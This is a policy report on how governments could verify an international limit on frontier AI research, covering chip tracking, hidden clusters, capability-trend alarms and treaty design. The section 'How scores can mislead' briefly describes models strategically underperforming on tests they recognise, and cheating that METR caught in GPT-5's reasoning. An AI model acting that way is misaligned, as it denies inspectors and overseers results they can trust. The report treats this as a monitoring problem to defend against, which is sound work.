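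| Method | Works well down to | Some help down to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 1,000 | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Power monitoring | No size | 10,000 | Many factories draw similar power |
| Sales and supply records | 1,000 | 16 | Resale and smuggling |
| Compulsory registration | 16 | – | Depends on honest owners |
| Physical inspection | 100 | 16 | Needs a suspected address |
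| Watching the black market | 16 | 1,000 and above is harder | Covers only chips traded illegally |
| Location checks in firmware | No size | 16 | A state could probably defeat them |

Registration and inspection look strong here because the government searching for the cluster wants to find it. If that government were hiding the cluster, foreign inspectors would have to rely mostly on images, supply records, intelligence and informants.

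### Chips sold before the agreement

Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, based on company reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten, who also draw on Epoch's data, use a figure of 20.2 million chips. The stock has kept growing since, because the computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months.

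Most of this stock is easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Plan A assumes that about 99% sits in large data centers that governments could declare. But the total is 20.2 million, so the remaining 1% is about 200,000, enough for 100 projects that use 2,000 each.

Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributed the rest only to broad groups, with 1.12 million going to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. However, an inspector can know who bought a chip without knowing where it is now.

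Smuggling makes this problem much worse in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

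Mismatched customs records are one clue to undeclared clusters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. A mismatch like this can show that chips entered a country, but not which building they went to. Smaller deals would be hard to notice in national figures. Allen describes eight smuggling networks that each gave journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, or about 3,200 chips at the same prices.

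Estimates of China's total capacity are also too rough to expose a hidden site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates. One added up chip supplies, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud access, to reach about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other reached 2.8 million based on the computing that China's AI industry seems to need. Although these estimates are close, they differ by about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to supply 50 of the 2,000-chip projects.

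| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Comparison | Share of the world's 20.2 million | Share of China's 2.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | The example project | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | Satellite limit without concealment | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal, but possible | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 660,000 | Median smuggling estimate | 3.3% | 24% |

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. Authorities would secure those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Governments could buy chips, including broken ones, from smaller owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site. Under the draft treaty, governments have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years.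 The delay gives a dishonest state time to move chips, so governments would benefit from tracking each other's chips well before they sign an agreement.

### Gaming cards

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers such hardware in principle, because it limits a cluster's computing power and memory, whatever chips the cluster contains. If a gaming card had a sixth of an H100's speed and 24 gigabytes of memory, it would take 96 cards to match the speed of 16 H100s, but 54 would already exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

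Gaming cards are a poor choice for a large secret project. Matching 2,000 H100s would take 12,000 gaming cards, which would draw almost five megawatts at 400 watts each. They are more useful to a small group, or to a project that spreads its machines over many buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, checks must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Research agents are even easier to spread across sites, because separate copies of a model can work without exchanging much data. The draft forbids linking scattered chips to get around the limit, but inspectors have no practical way to check every home and office.

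### Testing an idea and using it

Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and the methods above would probably miss one. The usual reply is that such a cluster can test ideas but is too small to use them in a large training run. Eight H100s would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so their owner would have to use any discovery on a larger cluster, where inspectors could review the training code.

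The reply is much weaker for the 2,000-chip project. If it paused its other work, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks at 40% of peak speed, one of 10²⁵ in five months and one of 10²⁶ in four years. With the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, those times would fall to six days, two months and 19 months. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The project could complete a run of that size in about six weeks even without the faster arithmetic, so it might use some of its discoveries without using monitored chips.

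Clusters of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents are therefore the most worrying. They are big enough to put a good idea to use, but too small for satellites to find reliably. Such a cluster is probably easiest to find when its owner buys or diverts the chips, because the building may look like any other once the chips are running.

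## Using capability trends as indirect evidence

Even if inspectors never find a hidden cluster, its owner may want to use or sell the models it produces, and outsiders can sometimes test those models. Scher includes such tests in his catalog. If an agreement limits both compute and research, models should improve slowly, so a model that improves much faster suggests that someone has gained compute or made research progress. Scher thinks the method would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development, for example because governments refused closer monitoring.

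### Setting the forecast and the alarm

Inspectors need a measure of AI ability they can forecast, and the best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Testing one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers must check whether the agent cheated.

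An inspectorate could use such a measure as follows:

1. Before the agreement takes effect, it forecasts how fast time horizons would grow if everyone complied.
2. Every three months, it tests each developer's best models, including internal ones, on private tasks that no developer has seen.
3. It raises an alarm if a result exceeds the forecast by more than the measurement error, perhaps on two tests in a row.
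4. The developer then has a fixed time, such as 30 days, to explain the gap and supply records that support the explanation.

The forecast is the weakest part. Inspectors can't just extend the past trend, because the agreement is supposed to change it, and Scher warns that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how compute and research affect a model's abilities. Even without an agreement, forecasts can fail within weeks. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Steady growth toward her forecast would have given about seven hours by then. However, the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes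 seven, so an alarm that allowed for measurement error would not have gone off.

The alarm level will cause disputes too. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. With a single alarm level, developers and inspectors would argue over differences like this one. A low level that leads to questions and a higher one that leads to a visit might work better.

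### What METR found in November 2026

No government has a research limit to check yet, but METR's work shows how well outsiders can detect and explain a change in the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, but did worse on some tasks that need judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A secret program that mainly improved models' judgment might therefore hardly affect the measured time horizon.

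Pretraining loss is a more basic measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before it has had any reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards and published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

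Inspectors would need to track both loss and capability scores. Techkoll reports that two capability indexes show no break matching the one in loss, so an inspector who watched only capability scores would have missed it. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as extended reasoning, and that this skill raises index scores but does not lower loss. Tracking loss alone would have missed the earlier arrival of reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

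They would also need to know what caused the break in OpenAI's loss, which the figures don't show. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. In its account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so once it solved this, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a lot of spare compute all at once.

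METR had far more evidence for its assessment of Anthropic, including interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The published part of its case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

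*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, disputes AI's role in speeding up capability gains. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic might have benefited later from the same training method.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic's redactions cover most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Even with that evidence, METR was unsure, since much of it had several plausible interpretations (METR). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion about it. An inspectorate would need those figures to judge a developer's explanation, so the agreement should give it the right to see them and share them with the other governments.

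### How long a gap takes to show

Suppose the forecast time horizon doubles every 12 months, but the time horizon of one developer's best model doubles every 6 months, and both start at 10 hours. After t months, the forecast is 10 × 2^(t/12) hours and the developer's best model is at 10 × 2^(t/6) hours, which is 2^(t/12) times the forecast.

When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it reported an upper bound of 2.3 times the estimate. If inspectors use that as their measurement error, the gap between the model and the forecast exceeds it after 12 × log₂(2.3), or 14.4 months. After a year, the model is at 40 hours and the forecast at 20, still within the error. With tests every three months, inspectors first detect the gap at month 15, when the model is at 57 hours and the forecast at 24. If the error were as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper bound was 5.5 times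 the estimate, the gap would take two and a half years to exceed it.

For other growth rates, the wait in months is

log₂(error) ÷ (1/observed doubling time − 1/forecast doubling time)

| Situation | Forecast doubling time | Observed doubling time | Wait if the error is a factor of 1.5 | Wait if it is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 12 months | 6 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Growth at METR's November rate | 12 months | 3.6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
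| A small excess | 12 months | 10 months | 35 months | 72 months |
| A company ignores a 15% compute cap | 7 months | 3.6 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| A company uses 21% under a 15% cap | 7 months | 6 months | 25 months | 50 months |

The last two rows assume that time horizons would double every 3.6 months without a cap and that progress slows as Tadepalli's formula implies. A company that ignored the cap entirely would set off the alarm within a year. The company that hid 6,000 of its 100,000 chips, and so used 21% of its compute on capabilities, could continue for four years before setting it off.

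Inspectors can do somewhat better by comparing growth rates instead of single scores, because a mistake in the human completion times affects early and late tests alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It could not test for the bias that would arise if METR's harder tasks had gone to more skilled people.

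The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small model could therefore appear to be improving faster just because it is passing through the easy range.

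All these waits start when the first unusually good model becomes available for testing, which may be long after the research began. Suppose a secret team spends six months on experiments, four months on a large training run and two weeks on tests. With the wait from the earlier example added, the alarm would sound about 25 months after the team started work. The delay can also make an honest developer look guilty, since a model released in the agreement's first year may use discoveries made the year before.

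### How scores can mislead

A developer can keep its best model away from inspectors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes internal models. An agreement could require developers to submit every registered model, but inspectors cannot test a model they don't know exists. Capability trends that raise no alarm are therefore very weak evidence that no secret project exists.

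A model can also score below its ability on a test, because the developer trained it to fail or because the model recognizes the test and underperforms on its own. METR checked for this in 2025 by using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

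That approach relies on honest answers from the developer and on a model whose written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Less trusting inspectors could bring out the model's hidden abilities through further training, as the AI Futures Project suggests, but they would need a secure way to train a copy inside the developer's facility.

Training a model to the test raises its scores more than its general ability. Private tasks make this harder, and if a model improves on public tests but not on private ones, its developer probably trained it to the test. An agreement would give developers little reason to inflate scores, but they might still do so to attract customers, which would cause false alarms.

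Tests also run out of hard tasks. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Replacing the tasks can also shift the trend. METR's January revision changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Inspectors should therefore keep copies of older models and retest them whenever the tasks change, so that they don't mistake the effect of new tasks for a breakthrough.

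### What an alarm justifies

An honest developer may have a good explanation for a jump, and inspectors can check the most likely ones:

| Explanation | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|
| The model uses more inference compute on each task | Whether the gain disappears when old and new models have the same token limit |
| The developer made a larger training run that the agreement permits | The compute accounts |
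| The research took place before the agreement | Whether the code matches hashes that the developer filed on the first day |
| The developer copied a rival's model by training on its output | The training data, and whether the gain stops near the rival's level |
| The model practiced on similar tasks | Its score on newly written tasks |

Copying also complicates the forecast. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. The forecast for each developer therefore depends on what the others release, and one violation could raise suspicions about several companies.

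If none of the explanations holds up, inspectors have good reason to demand more records, trace a larger sample of jobs or visit at short notice. They do not have grounds to declare a breach, because they know only that a model is better than expected, not which research improved it, who did that research or when. Scher also concludes that test results can only indicate a need for further investigation. However, the agreement could make it a violation to refuse an explanation or withhold the supporting records, and inspectors could establish such a violation without knowing what caused the improvement.

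## Judging compliance from the combined evidence

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the core task of the International Atomic Energy Agency as detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time. The agency does not try to account for every gram. For plutonium, it counts eight kilograms as significant, roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month.

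A research limit needs the same two numbers: the size of violation that matters and the time other governments need to respond. Nobody has agreed on either. A few dozen forbidden experiments would matter under a strict ban but hardly under a compute cap. A government might need several months to organize sanctions or restart its own research, so discovering a rival's violation after two years could be too late for either response to help much.

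Panda also distinguishes nuclear safeguards, which check one state's civilian program, from arms control, in which the parties judge one another's conduct. A limit agreed between the United States and China would be mostly arms control, so the two countries would judge each other's compliance unless they created a neutral body to do it.

### What three imperfect checks add up to

Suppose audits would catch a certain violation within a year 50% of the time, whistleblowers 40% and intelligence services 30%. If the three checks are independent, all of them miss it 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the time, so at least one catches it 79% of the time. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

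The combined detection rate is lower if the checks share a weakness. If the violator has a spy in the inspectorate in a fifth of cases and evades all three checks in those cases, the combined rate falls to 71%, even with each check's overall rate unchanged. It falls to 50% if the two weaker checks catch only violations that the audits also catch. Adding a mediocre check that fails for different reasons can therefore raise the combined rate more than improving an existing check.

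Checks also produce false alarms. The table assumes that the checks are independent and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state in a given year. The last two columns show the probability of cheating given the results, for governments that initially put it at 10% and 50% respectively.

| Checks that raise an alarm | Chance if the state cheats | Chance if it is honest | Cheating, from 10% | Cheating, from 50% |
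|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 86% | 3% | 20% |
| One | 44% | 14% | 27% | 76% |
| Two or three | 35% | 0.7% | 84% | 98% |

After a single alarm, the trusting government would probably ask questions, while the suspicious one might prepare to leave the agreement. Panda advises against worst-case thinking in verification, and the table shows one reason. The parties should therefore decide in advance what each kind of evidence allows them to do. One alarm might entitle inspectors to records and a visit, and two independent alarms might justify a formal accusation. Two alarms that rest on the same forged document should count as one.

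Pieces of evidence can seem to conflict when they do not. If the job logs at declared sites show no violations and a whistleblower reports chips in an undeclared warehouse, the logs hardly weaken the report, because they would look the same whether or not the warehouse held any chips.

### How far ahead a hidden project could get

At METR's November rate, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a project that stayed hidden for six months would multiply its models' time horizon by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. A developer with a tenth of its research compute is estimated to move six times more slowly. At that pace, six months would multiply the time horizon by only 2^(6/21.6), or about 1.2, and a 3.2-fold gain would take three years.

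This assumes that the project starts with the best existing model and advances at a steady pace while everyone else makes no progress. The steady pace is the most doubtful assumption, because METR measured the 3.6-month rate while developers were adding chips, which a hidden project would struggle to do. Better models might also speed up the project's research. A longer time horizon on software tasks is only a rough guide to military or economic advantage.

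If the three checks catch 79% of violations each year and the risk of detection is spread evenly, the fast project has a 46% chance of lasting six months undetected, and the slow one has less than a 1% chance of lasting three years. The second figure is too low, since whatever hid the project in its first year would probably still hide it in its third. But tracking chips still helps even when it doesn't find them all, because a project with fewer chips has to stay hidden for longer.

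### Plan A

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains that the two governments would allow chip sales only to licensed customers and put auditors in chip factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, which each side could inspect on the other's territory.

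According to *Executive summary*, each country would first declare its compute. Both countries would then stop all new training, probably by restricting chips to inference, and resume it only after long negotiations. From then on, both governments would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.

Developers would also have to publish all their AI research. An unpublished method in a monitored training run would then be evidence of secret work. However, a hidden project could use everything the others published. In the scenario, the two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's chips. A government could then respond to cheating before anyone had ruled on it, though acting on a false alarm would be extremely damaging.

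The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If 1.5% of China's 2.7 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, a covert project there would have about 40,000, a twentieth of what OpenAI used for research and training in 2025. A long delay is therefore plausible. But the median estimate of smuggled chips in China is 660,000. If most of those stayed hidden, the covert project would have over half of what OpenAI used, and the delay could be far shorter.

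### MIRI's staged treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could last for decades. It would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. In the final stage, a secret discovery would be hard to use, because chip tracking would leave a violator with little compute of its own and monitored training runs could use only approved methods.

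Under one of the draft's definitions, the parties would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. This presumption does not cover small experiments.

Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. The researchers chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, but this leaves much less time between a violation and its consequences.

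### What could start now, and what waiting would cost

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with essentially no preparation, using auditors and interviews with whistleblowers. An international version would take longer to negotiate, but many of its checks need no new technology.

| Time needed | Checks |
|---|---|
| Months | Declarations of chips and models, filed hashes, audits of job logs, interviews, whistleblower channels, satellite searches for large sites |
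| One to two years | Plan A's monitoring equipment for declared data centers |
| Two to five years | Location checks that a competent state could not defeat |
| No reliable estimate | Finding every eight-chip cluster, proving what an experiment was for |

Governments could develop the slower checks together before they agree on any limit. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare these checks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for further testing. American and Soviet scientists did similar work in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods.

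If governments stop training before the equipment is ready, they would probably fall back on shutting data centers down, which would be expensive. Carnegie Endowment researchers estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. The world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would draw about 20 gigawatts, at one megawatt per 1,000, so idling them all for a year would cost around $100 billion. This figure is rough because the Carnegie estimate is for new sites, and it excludes the losses of everyone who relies on AI.

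David (in Somerville) points out that verification tools would let the data centers reopen, and expects a treaty to be cheaper and more likely if the tools are closer to ready. Shutting down the data centers also provides less security than scrapping the chips, since the owner can switch the chips back on.

### Who decides

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The technical body's director could immediately change which research is restricted if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The agreement could therefore adapt quickly to a new training method, but the council could not find either country in violation without that country's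 consent.

In practice, each government would reach its own verdict and choose its own response, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and possibly going as far as disrupting the other's AI development. The draft includes a dispute process to prevent unnecessary responses. Plan A leaves more undecided, and the review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions.

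The parties could at least agree on the facts. An accuser would name the site, the dates and the rule. The accused state would have to preserve its records at once, then have, say, 30 days to supply logs, rerun disputed jobs or admit inspectors from a third country. A panel with members from both sides and third countries would answer narrow questions, such as whether a building held undeclared chips or whether a model was registered. It would publish any dissent, so neither side could block a finding.

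An accuser may not want to reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. It could use intelligence from these sources to choose where inspectors go, and base the accusation on what the inspectors find. The penalty should fit the violation. A company that misreported some chip-hours might lose twice as many from its next allowance, while a hidden data center might entitle the other party to suspend its own limits.

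### Whether this is good enough

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a deal such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China were determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Supporters of this plan accept imperfect verification because they consider the alternative worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

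Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He would instead slow down and seek coordination with China while keeping export controls. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two, spent on making AI safer, could greatly reduce the risk. A two-year delay can tolerate weaker verification than a twenty-year delay. Over ten years, even the slow hidden project described above would lengthen its time horizon 47-fold, while under a complete ban nobody else would have made any progress.

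Some critics think cheating would become much easier to hide after a breakthrough. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked how a deal could last once both governments knew of an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on a few chips. Each could run it in secret and would know the other could too. None of the proposed checks solves this problem, which is the strongest argument for restricting the research itself.

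*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a different objection, that Plan A might be unacceptable in Washington precisely because it would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment, and better sensors would not settle that dispute.

Others fear surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the main direct effect of Plan A's chip rules would probably be slightly more expensive chips. This hardly addresses the monitoring of researchers, which a research ban would need more than a chip rule would. In a discussion of the review, a defender of Plan A said the plan would still work if companies left a much larger share of customers' exchanges unrecorded. That would protect privacy but leave auditors with less to check.

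A long slowdown would also postpone medical and economic benefits. *Introducing Plan A* adds that the delay would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Ending without a rush

Arms control agreements often decay, so an AI agreement should include terms for ending it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most only set rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave.

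A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but encourages a rush, because developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months preparing for it. Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Once the conditions were met, the limits would rise in steps.

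For example, a compute cap that rose from 15% by five percentage points every three months would take two and a half years to reach 65%, about the share in Dean and Larsen's example of an unrestricted company. Inspectors could watch how models improved after each increase, and the parties could stop raising the cap if something went wrong.

A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. Finke chose that period so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. It protects them less when the departing state is a leading developer. At full speed, the time horizon of that state's AI systems could double in the first four months after the limits stopped applying, or sooner if the state had stockpiled data and untested ideas.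 Inspections should therefore continue through the whole notice period, with the limits still in force, so that the remaining members know how many chips the departing state has and what it is preparing to train.
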